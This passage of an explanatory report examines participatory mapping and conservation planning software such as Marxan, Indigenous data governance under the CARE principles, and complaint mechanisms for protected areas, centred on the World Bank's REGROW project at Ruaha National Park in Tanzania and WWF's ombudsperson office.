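Researchers have better evidence on what communities can do once they have a map. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. The researchers drew lots in front of leaders of the Indigenous federations to assign 39 communities to a monitoring programme and 37 to a comparison group.

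Each community in the programme chose three monitors. The monitors received training, monthly satellite alerts showing where trees had disappeared, and pay for a monthly patrol to investigate. The community then decided whether to confront the people responsible, call the authorities or do nothing. Three of the 39 communities never took part, two of them because illegal activity nearby made it unsafe for staff to visit. The researchers still counted all three in the programme group, which avoids making the programme look more effective by leaving out difficult places.

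| Period and communities | Estimated change in forest loss per community | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year, all | −8.4 hectares | −19.4 to +2.6 |
| First year, half at higher risk | −22.0 hectares | −46.3 to +2.3 |
| Second year, all | −3.3 hectares | −13.6 to +7.0 |

Rainforest Foundation US, which designed and ran the programme, summarises the results as a 52% drop in deforestation in the first year and 21% in the second. Those percentages match the estimates but omit their uncertainty. All three intervals include zero, so the trial alone cannot rule out that the programme had no effect. The first-year interval runs from a small increase in forest loss to a reduction larger than the comparison communities' average loss of about 16 hectares.

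Combining the trial with five similar ones elsewhere strengthens the evidence for a real effect. Across the six, community monitoring reduced natural resource use by a smaller but statistically clear amount. The effect in Peru may have looked weaker in the second year partly because a government campaign against coca growing seems to have reduced forest loss in some comparison communities.

The programme raised the share of residents who named the monitors as the authority over the forest by 22.5 percentage points, but it made residents less willing to contribute to patrols. If a funder stopped paying the monitors, a community might have fewer volunteers for patrols than it had before the programme.

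The trial tested monitoring in communities that had already mapped their land. All 76 had GPS coordinates for it, and 79% had full legal title, so the results do not show that mapping a territory protects it, or that patrols would work where boundaries are disputed. The trial also tested alerts, training and pay together, so it cannot show how much the satellite data contributed.

### Putting the map into planning software

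A planner can enter a community's map into a program such as Marxan in three main ways, and the community gives up something different with each.

| How the map enters | What the program may do | What the community concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-out units | Never select the mapped places | Little inside the line, but the program may take anything outside it |
| Targets | Select some of the mapped places, as long as a set share stays open | The remaining share, which may include the best places |
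| Costs | Select any mapped place if the alternatives cost more | Possibly all of it |

Suppose a village fishes 100 hectares of reef, and the planner sets a target of keeping 75% open. The program can then close 25 hectares. If those 25 hectares supply 60% of the fish, the village loses more than half its catch even though the plan meets its target. The planner could avoid this by setting a target for catch instead of area, but fishers would have to reveal which spots are best.

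In Sogod Bay in the Philippines, Kockel and colleagues set targets for habitat protection and fishing access, counting each fishing method in each community as a separate fishery. They found that 75% was the highest share of every fishery's grounds that a plan could keep open while protecting 20% of each habitat. They then removed some of the detail about the fisheries to see who would lose fishing grounds.

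| Fishing data in the program | Fisheries losing more than a quarter of their grounds | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|
| All near-shore methods, by community | None | No more than 25% |
| Five commonest methods, by community | About 2% | 93% |
| All near-shore methods, by municipality | About 5% | 61–80% |

One community's pot-trap fishers, whose method was not among the five most common, bore the 93% loss. The most detailed plan set aside only 4.7% more area than the plan based on five methods, and 7.6% more than the municipal plan. The researchers also asked how important each fishing ground was but did not use the answers, so even the fairest plan might have closed some of the best grounds.

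In a Brazilian study, *Integrating local ecological knowledge into systematic conservation planning for seahorse conservation*, Borges, Adams and colleagues (2025) looked for places to reduce threats to seahorses in an estuary where people were already allowed to fish. They locked out planning units that residents had marked as important to their economy, so Marxan could not select them. They ran Marxan twice, once with seahorse data from fishers and once with data from scientists' underwater surveys.

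The two plans agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some agreement was likely because both plans used the same maps of mangroves, threats and locked-out areas. But when the researchers compared either plan with the places that fishers wanted to prioritise, the score was only 0.02.

Most of that gap came from the fishers marking much smaller areas. They also marked nothing on the Ariquindá river, which is busy with tourist boats, and the researchers suggest that tensions there may have made fishers reluctant to name it. A planner who uses fishers' knowledge of seahorses but ignores their views on where to act is using them as unpaid surveyors.

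These comparisons show that local data can change a plan on a computer, but not that it changes the boundary a government finally adopts. The Great Bear Sea planners used cultural maps in a real plan, but the maps' effect is hard to judge without a similar plan that left them out.

### Boundaries, neighbours and people left out

Mapping can turn a flexible arrangement into a fixed one. Suppose two groups of herders share a well, and custom lets either of them use it in a drought. If each group marks the well as its own, officials may decide which map is right and give that group a title that lets it exclude the other. This could start a dispute even between groups that had shared the well peacefully for generations.

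This objection is serious for maps that assign every place to one owner, but weaker for maps used in conservation planning, because a planner can exclude the well from proposed protected areas without deciding who owns it. The map can show both groups' rights, and the planner would need consent from both before proposing any restrictions.

The people who attend a mapping workshop may also forget or ignore other people's uses. Both ENDS's *Participatory Mapping* calls decisions about who takes part, and especially what to leave off the map, inherently political. In Sogod Bay, village officials nominated the participants and could have favoured their friends. The researchers asked the officials to include different kinds of fishers, and women made up about a quarter of the participants, close to their estimated share of all fishers in the bay. A study of a Malaysian marine park, *Eliciting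 local knowledge of ecosystem services using participatory mapping and Photovoice*, recommends separate groups so that everyone has an equal chance to contribute.

Herders are harder to include because many may be far away on the day of a mapping workshop. Including them in the mapping takes several visits in different seasons, or travelling with them. Grist reports, however, that herders in Chad combine participatory maps with satellite data and predictive AI to anticipate droughts and secure their migration routes.

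Outsiders can also use a map for purposes its makers didn't intend. *Border rules and governance* points out that conservationists and activists often want maps of the same land for different reasons. A community might map its forest to support a land claim, and a conservation agency might then use the map to design a reserve there.

### Exposure of sensitive places

Some mapping data should stay private. The Waorani maps mark mineral licks, where animals gather, and those locations are as useful to poachers as to Waorani hunters. A map of burial sites could attract looters.

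Hiding a grave's exact location is only a partial solution. If a planner locks out a small circle around the grave, anyone who sees the plan can guess that it is in the middle. A much larger, irregular area with the grave away from its centre makes the grave harder to locate. The planner does not need to know why the area is off limits.

Another risk is that a machine learning model can reveal places that nobody disclosed. Suppose elders share the locations of 40 licks and keep another 20 secret. A model trained on the 40 might learn that licks occur on clay banks near certain streams, and then predict where many of the other 20 are. Removing the 40 points from the published map would not prevent this.

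### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of Indigenous data, published the CARE principles in 2019. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. FAIR makes sharing easier but does not address who should benefit from it or who may refuse it.

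| CARE principle | What it means | What it could require of a planning project |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people whom the data describe should gain from their use | Share the results in a usable form and pay for mapping work |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples decide how others use their data | Let the community keep the master copy and approve each use |
| Responsibility | Data users must show how their work supports the people concerned | Train local technicians and report what the software did with the data |
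| Ethics | People's rights and wellbeing come first, including in future uses | Look for possible harm before publishing or reusing anything |

The principles do not prescribe any software, but the simplest way to apply the second one is to keep the data on the community's own computers. Mapeo works offline, and CAPTAIN can too. But the Waorani team uploaded data to Mapbox, an online mapping service, to design its printed maps. A project can therefore start offline and still end up relying on a company's servers, though this does not mean anyone misused the Waorani data.

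Once outsiders have a copy of the data, the community depends on agreements to control how it is used. A good agreement would name the purpose, the people who may see the data and the date by which they must delete it, and would forbid model training unless the community separately consents. A general request to follow good practice is much weaker. For example, *Ecuador court case* (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Waorani ruling in a database whose users are asked to follow the CARE principles, but such a notice cannot stop anyone from ignoring them.

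Governments may prefer to keep all the relevant data in one system. UNDP's *From data subjects to digital sovereigns* (2025) proposes a national "Nature ID" that would link data on biodiversity, land tenure and Indigenous rights. Planners would find it harder to overlook a community's claim. But a central system would make a leak more damaging, and a hostile government could use it against the people it was meant to help. A safer version would show planners that a claim exists and whom to ask, and leave the details with the community.

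### Withdrawing data

Planners who use Marxan can easily honour a community's right to withdraw its data, because Marxan does not learn from data. They delete the file and run the program again. They should still keep the community's area locked out of reserve selection, or the community would risk its land by asking for its data back.

Withdrawing a community's data from a trained model is hard because training adjusts the model's settings using all the data together, so no particular setting holds one community's contribution. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without that community's data. This is realistic for a small model such as CAPTAIN, which can be trained on a desktop computer. Retraining a large commercial model could cost millions of dollars, and a company is unlikely to do it for one village.

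Developers can plan ahead so that they have less retraining to do when a community withdraws its data. If 50 communities contribute data, for example, developers can train ten small models on five communities' data each, then combine the predictions. If one community withdraws, they need to retrain only one of the ten. The combined model may be less accurate, because each small model learns from less data. Quicker methods adjust a trained model to reduce the influence of particular data, but it is difficult to prove that none of that influence remains.

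None of these methods can take back a map that people have already downloaded. Before they share anything, communities should therefore learn which uses they could later reverse. Keeping the most sensitive places out of the training data is safer than trying to remove them afterwards.

### Who leads the project

In a January 2026 commentary for Mongabay, McKalee Steen, an environmental researcher and citizen of the Cherokee Nation, and the data scientist Magali de Bruyn argued that Indigenous experts should guide the development of AI for conservation as well as have a say over their data. They wanted developers to design these tools with Indigenous partners, but left open whether traditional knowledge should go into an AI system at all. They gave a sea-ice forecasting service led by Alaska Natives as an example, and warned that building trust cannot be rushed.

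Leadership also depends on money, which Sámi organisations lack. Lars Ailo Bongo of the Sámi AI Lab told Grist that Norway, Sweden and Finland should pay for a larger centre. He also warned against outside funding that leaves Indigenous peoples as a small minority partner. A community in that position could own all its map data but be outvoted on how the software should use it.

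## The record of grievance mechanisms

Even after a community has mapped its land, kept control of the data and agreed to a protected area, rangers may impound its cattle, and its members then need somewhere to complain. Courts can order the strongest remedies, but governments can ignore their orders for years, as Kenya has done with the Ogiek. Many conservation projects and their funders therefore run grievance mechanisms, which let people seek a remedy without going to court. In the best-documented case, around Ruaha National Park in Tanzania, a complaint helped stop the project's funding within a year, but by early 2026 it had not brought villagers the compensation they asked for.

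### Who hears complaints

The nearest place to complain is usually a desk that the project runs. Its staff, or a village committee they have trained, take complaints by phone or in person and try to settle them locally. This works for a late payment or a field trampled by elephants, but less well when someone reports a beating by a ranger, because the agency that employs the ranger may also run the desk.

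Some organisations also have an ombudsperson, who takes complaints about any of their projects and works separately from the project staff. Large lenders have independent panels that investigate whether the lender followed its own rules. The World Bank has an Inspection Panel for investigations and a separate mediation service, according to Accountability Toolkit's *World Bank Complaint Pathfinder*. These panels judge the lender and have no authority over rangers or governments, so a herder can win her case without getting an order against the people who took her cattle.

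The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out eight tests of a good mechanism:

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust it, and somebody answers for its fairness |
| Accessible | People know about it, and language, cost or fear does not keep them away |
| Predictable | Each stage has a time limit, and people know what outcomes are possible |
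| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and expert advice they need |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see how well it performs |
| Rights-compatible | Remedies meet international human rights standards |
| A source of learning | The organisation uses complaints to prevent further harm |
| Based on dialogue | Users help design it, and it settles complaints by discussion |

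The last test, which applies to mechanisms that an organisation runs for its own operations, can conflict with accessibility. WWF Mesoamerica's *Complaints Resolution Process* relies on direct dialogue and does not accept anonymous complaints, although people may ask for confidentiality. These rules are reasonable in a dispute about tree planting, but they could stop someone who is afraid of armed guards from complaining.

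### The rules a complaint can invoke

A lender's panel examines whether the lender's staff followed written policies, not whether a park is fair, so a complaint is strongest if it identifies a policy that they broke. The World Bank introduced new standards in October 2018, but older projects, including the one at Ruaha, stayed under the previous policies.

| Subject | Older policy | Current standard |
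|---|---|---|
| Lost homes and lost access to land | Operational Policy 4.12 | Environmental and Social Standard 5 (ESS5) |
| Indigenous peoples | Operational Policy 4.10, which requires consultation and broad community support | ESS7, which requires consent for relocation, harm to customary land or serious harm to cultural heritage |
| Information and complaints | Several policies | ESS10 |

Both resettlement rules cover economic displacement, so herders can invoke them when a park closes their pasture, even if nobody has to move. ESS7 also covers "historically underserved traditional local communities" in sub-Saharan Africa, where some governments reject the term "Indigenous".

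A complaint about cyclone recovery in Mozambique cites two of the newer standards, ESS5 and ESS10, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Cyclone Idai Kenneth Emergency Recovery and Resilience Project*. The Bank's board approved an investigation in March 2026, and the parties then chose mediation, which can last up to a year. But none of these rules helps people whose government funds a park without the Bank's money.

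### The complaint about Ruaha

In 2017 the World Bank approved a $150 million credit for REGROW, a project to attract tourists to four protected areas in southern Tanzania. One was Ruaha National Park. A 2007 boundary notice had put 33 villages inside the park, and many people there and nearby depended on grazing land in the park. The dates below come mainly from the World Bank Inspection Panel (2024) and the World Bank's *First Progress Report on the Implementation of Management’s Action Plan* (2026).

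| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The government issues the boundary notice |
| September 2017 | The World Bank approves REGROW |
| October 2022 | A minister announces that villages will have to move, according to residents |
| April 2023 | The Oakland Institute, an American think tank, tells the Bank about alleged violence by rangers |
| June 2023 | Two villagers complain to the Inspection Panel |
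| August 2023 | Bank managers deny breaking any rules |
| October 2023 | The government redraws the boundary |
| April 2024 | The Bank suspends payments |
| September 2024 | The Inspection Panel issues its findings |
| November 2024 | Tanzania cancels the project |
| April 2025 | The Bank's board approves an action plan |
| February 2026 | The Bank declares the plan complete, and villagers file a new complaint |

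The two villagers asked the panel to keep their names confidential because they feared retaliation. They complained of violence, cattle seizures, planned evictions and the Bank's failure to apply its policy on Indigenous peoples. At first the panel agreed to investigate only the violence and the cattle seizures. It saw no plausible link between the project and the alleged loss of Indigenous identity. It also said it could not assess resettlement until the government signed a new boundary notice, according to a passage quoted in the villagers' *Second Request for Inspection* (2024).

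The government issued that notice a month later. The villagers complained again, and in May 2024 the panel added resettlement to its investigation. By then the boundary the villagers had tried to challenge in advance had been law for seven months. The parks agency listed five villages inside it, while the villagers counted at least 23, with more than 21,000 people.

The World Bank Inspection Panel found that the Bank had broken its policies on resettlement, environmental assessment and project supervision in the REGROW project in Tanzania. The project gave rangers patrol equipment, though no weapons, and used the area they patrolled as a measure of success. Bank staff had not recognised that more patrols would keep herders off their pasture. Under the Bank's policy, that loss of access counted as involuntary resettlement, so the people affected were entitled to help restoring their livelihoods.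 Tanzanian law offered no compensation for the lost access.

The panel also found that the Bank had not examined the rangers' rules on the use of force, which allowed rangers to shoot at fleeing suspects in some circumstances. Bank teams had visited the project 19 times since its approval but recorded none of the alleged violence until March 2024. They had gone mainly to villages outside the parks that were receiving livelihood support.

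Tanzania denied the allegations of abuse. The parks agency said its rangers were also in danger, and that 50 had died in conflicts across the country between 2018 and 2024. The panel found that the Bank had helped expand patrols without checking the risk to residents. ICIJ's *Advocacy group files formal grievance claiming World Bank ‘failed’ to address harm* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the Bank's failures "have resulted in serious harm". Because the panel was investigating the Bank, its findings do not establish which rangers attacked whom.

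### What the suspension could achieve

The complaint changed the Bank's position. In June 2024 its managers corrected their earlier denial and admitted that they had underestimated the risks of resettlement, violence and lost livelihoods. Two months earlier, they had suspended payments after finding that Tanzania had started preparing to resettle people without following the agreed rules.

By the time of the suspension, a year after the Oakland Institute's warning, the Bank had paid out most of the money. A Tanzanian official put the payments at $125 million, according to MyJoyOnline, while ICIJ reports $100 million. The Bank was therefore withholding between a sixth and a third of the credit.

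Tanzania then gave up the rest of the funding. The World Bank states that Tanzania made the decision to cancel REGROW, although campaigners and journalists have often credited the Bank. Cancellation also ended the Bank's legal right to insist on its resettlement rules, so a government in that position can free itself from the conditions by giving up some money.

### What villagers have received

The project had closed, so the action plan had to use other funds. The most relevant of these is a $2.8 million grant for 45 villages, including the five that officially remain inside the park. It pays for small community grants, water supplies, cattle troughs and legal information. A $110 million programme supports climate projects in 65 districts but does not operate inside protected areas.

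The Oakland Institute's *Accountability Now* (2025) says that evictions, abuse and restrictions affected more than 84,000 people in at least 28 villages. The $2.8 million grant is not designed as compensation, but divided among them it would come to about $33 each. The Oakland Institute advised the complainants, so it is not a neutral source, but the grant would be small per person even if the true number were half as large.

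In February 2026 the World Bank reported that all parties had completed their actions under the plan. The Bank had recorded the grant project as completed in January 2025, when managers approved it. That was five months before the project's launch and more than two months before the board approved the action plan. By October 2025 the Bank had paid $1.14 million to the water board in charge of the project. A non-profit hired to support the villages had not begun its fieldwork when the status table was written, because of election restrictions. The Bank therefore counted actions as complete once officials had set up the promised projects, whether or not villagers had recovered what they lost.

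In its *Recommendation for Verification of the Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (July 2025), the Inspection Panel had proposed to check progress itself. The Bank's management, whose conduct the panel had criticised, issued the declaration of completion.

Villagers have more ways to complain than before. The project's local system recorded 73 complaints in September and October 2024, on matters ranging from lost farms to marriages, and some people took unresolved cases to court. The Bank also set up a national hotline, which received eight complaints related to REGROW after the cancellation. Three of them concerned the government's dealings with settlements around the park.

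In October 2025 Bank staff held an online meeting with a small group that included at least one of the original complainants. The group's members kept their cameras off and did not give their names. They asked for compensation for the park's earlier expansion, including lost livelihoods and seized cattle. Managers replied that the request was outside the project and the Bank's remit.

The threat of eviction also remains. In September 2025, the media reported that President Samia Suluhu Hassan had told an election rally that five villages would have to move. The government later assured the Bank and the UN that it had no plans to move them in the foreseeable future, and the Bank says it knows of no steps to do so. The Oakland Institute (2025) alleges that rangers killed two more villagers soon after the action plan was announced.

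Villagers filed their new complaint on 2 February 2026, just over 31 months after the first and more than 18 years after the 2007 boundary notice. This time they filed with the Bank's internal Grievance Redress Service. They want the park's 1998 boundaries restored, an end to restrictions on their livelihoods, and compensation, according to Rainforest Rescue's *World Bank project canceled, but villagers still face violence* (2026).

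### WWF's ombudsperson

WWF created its ombudsperson's office after BuzzFeed News reported in March 2019 that guards in parks WWF supported in Africa and Asia had beaten, raped and killed people. In response, WWF appointed the independent panel whose November 2020 report, *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation*, criticised its human rights record. The panel examined what WWF knew and how it responded, and did not decide whether particular guards had committed particular abuses. Goyal (2023) notes in *WWF's Ombudsperson Office* that an effective complaints mechanism was one of the panel's main recommendations.

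WWF took about five years to fully open its ombudsperson's office. In December 2020 the post was vacant and senior staff were still unclear about what it would involve, according to Accountability Counsel's *Independent Panel Reports On WWF And Makes Case For Accountability*. Gina Barbieri established the role in 2021, and WWF's international board approved its rules in September 2023. Ombuds Blog's *World Wildlife Fund Selects Next Ombuds* (2024) reports that Susana Rodriguez succeeded her in July 2024, with the task of moving the office from design to operation.

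Accounts differ on when the office opened. The *WWF Norway Fraud Report 2024* describes it as operational that year, but in July 2025 WWF's head said the organisation was still preparing to launch it, according to Resilience (2025). The office was handling all types of complaint by the time of the *WWF Norway Fraud Report 2025*. It most likely began with limited work and opened fully in 2025.

Under WWF's *Operating Framework for the Office of the Ombudsperson*, the office brings complainants and WWF together to negotiate a solution, and can pay some of the complainants' travel costs. During these talks, it does not investigate the facts or decide who was at fault. If the talks fail, the case goes to the board of the relevant WWF office, which arranges an assessment of whether WWF followed its own safeguards. The ombudsperson can confidentially recommend that WWF stop an activity, but cannot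 order it to.

The office accepts only complaints about events since June 2019, which excludes the abuses that BuzzFeed News reported and the violence that Baka villagers at Messok Dja complained of in 2018. It advises people who allege criminal violence to go to the police themselves, and warns complainants that it cannot guarantee their protection or anonymity.

Some rules support the independence of WWF's ombudsperson, who can serve no more than two four-year terms and can never take another full-time job with WWF. But the ombudsperson reports to WWF's director general, whereas the Green Climate Fund's complaint body reports directly to the fund's board, according to the GCF Independent Redress Mechanism's *Compliance Appraisal Report*.

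The office's caseload and results to 2026 are unclear. Its rules commit it to publishing case totals by region and by status (open, resolved or unresolved). Totals alone would not show whether a family in a "resolved" case could return to its forest or had only attended a meeting. Goyal had asked for a public case registry, an explicit commitment to help people obtain remedies, and a detailed plan for dealing with reprisals.

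WWF also cites an outside evaluation, which estimated that the organization had implemented 93% of its human rights commitments by March 2024. The ombudsperson's office had not begun its operational phase by then, so the figure is weak evidence about remedies.

Nobody seems to have measured how often complaints about protected areas bring redress. CAO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the office that handles complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector projects, counts more than 235 cases in over 60 countries since 1999. Those cases cover every kind of project, and the total doesn't show how many led to redress. A better measure would record whether the harm stopped, what each complainant got back, and how long it took.

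### Complaints about planning software

The villagers at Ruaha knew which agency ran the park and could point to a published boundary notice. When officials use a program to draft a boundary, the people who lose pasture to it may not even know about the program. The draft boundary should therefore come with a notice, in local languages, that names the program, the people who ran it and the official who can change the result. It may take a minister to change the legal boundary, even if a contractor may be able to redraw the map.

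To investigate a complaint, a reviewer would need these records:

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Program version, settings and random seeds | Whether somebody else can reproduce the plan |
| Every data layer, with its source and date | Whether a pasture or fishing ground was missing |
| Costs, weights and locked-out units, with the names of those who chose them | Whose losses counted, and who decided |
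| Rejected plans | Whether officials had an alternative that took less from the community |
| Changes that people made afterwards | Whether the program or an official drew the disputed line |

Managers who use patrol software should keep a record of its predictions, where rangers went and whom they stopped. They can delay publishing the predictions so that poachers cannot use them. An independent reviewer should be able to see all of the records, as well as confidential maps if the communities who own them agree. The records should be kept for as long as the protected area exists, because people may complain many years later, as they did at Ruaha.

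Complainants should also have a right to a rerun with corrected data. Suppose Marxan selects a village's pasture in 90 of 100 runs, and the villagers show that the cost layer recorded no grazing there. After the correction, the program selects the pasture in only 20 of 100 runs, so the missing data probably determined the boundary. The comparison needs many runs because two single runs can differ by chance.

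If the program still selects the pasture in 88 runs, the villagers may instead complain that the planner gave their losses too little weight or that nobody asked for their consent. Rerunning the program cannot resolve either complaint, so the reviewer must also be able to question the weights and recommend that planners lock the pasture out.

The mechanism should accept complaints about draft maps, because the Ruaha villagers lost their chance to stop the designation while waiting for a signed notice. It also needs the power to suspend designation while it investigates. A single complaint could then delay protection while loggers clear the forest. Officials can reduce that risk by suspending only the new restrictions on residents in the disputed area, keeping a temporary ban on new logging or mining permits, and setting a deadline for the decision.

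A funder's power to stop payments is weaker, as REGROW showed. A funder could put money for remedies into a separate account at the start, and the agreement could include duties that continue if the government cancels the project.

Protection from reprisal has to cover complaint data as well. A herder who complains about losing a grazing route may be admitting to an offence under the park's rules. If her complaint entered the rangers' database, patrol software could use the location in it to send them to her. Complaint records should stay outside the park agency's systems, and nobody should use them to train a model or plan patrols. People should be able to complain anonymously or through a representative, and an outside body should investigate any retaliation.

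### The reach of AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would not require most of this. Its main obligations apply to high-risk uses, including those listed in an annex under eight headings, such as employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The annex does not list choosing protected areas. A ministry could use CAPTAIN to choose them without the record-keeping and human oversight required of high-risk systems, and residents would not get the Act's right to an explanation. The European Commission can add uses only under the existing headings, so covering conservation planning would probably take new legislation.

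Marxan and prioritizr may not count as AI under the EU AI Act, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some established optimisation methods. Patrol software is closer to the uses the Act regulates, but the Act's rules on predicting crime mainly concern assessments of individual people. PAWS predicts poaching in squares of land, so it would probably fall outside those rules. The Act generally does not apply when a ministry outside the EU uses software to draw a boundary in its own country.

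The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is broader because it covers public authorities' use of AI without restricting it to listed sectors. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, states must give people enough information to challenge its use and an effective way to complain. A system that helps draw a boundary that takes a community's pasture could qualify. But the convention binds only states that ratify it, and its first signatories were mostly European.

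An older environmental treaty, the Aarhus Convention of 1998, may be more useful for obtaining the data. It gives the public a right to environmental information, including the economic analyses and assumptions used in environmental decisions. A cost layer fits that description well, whether or not the program counts as AI. However, most parties to the convention are in Europe and Central Asia, and Tanzania is not a party. Even where the convention applies, the right to see a cost layer does not oblige officials to correct it and run the program again.
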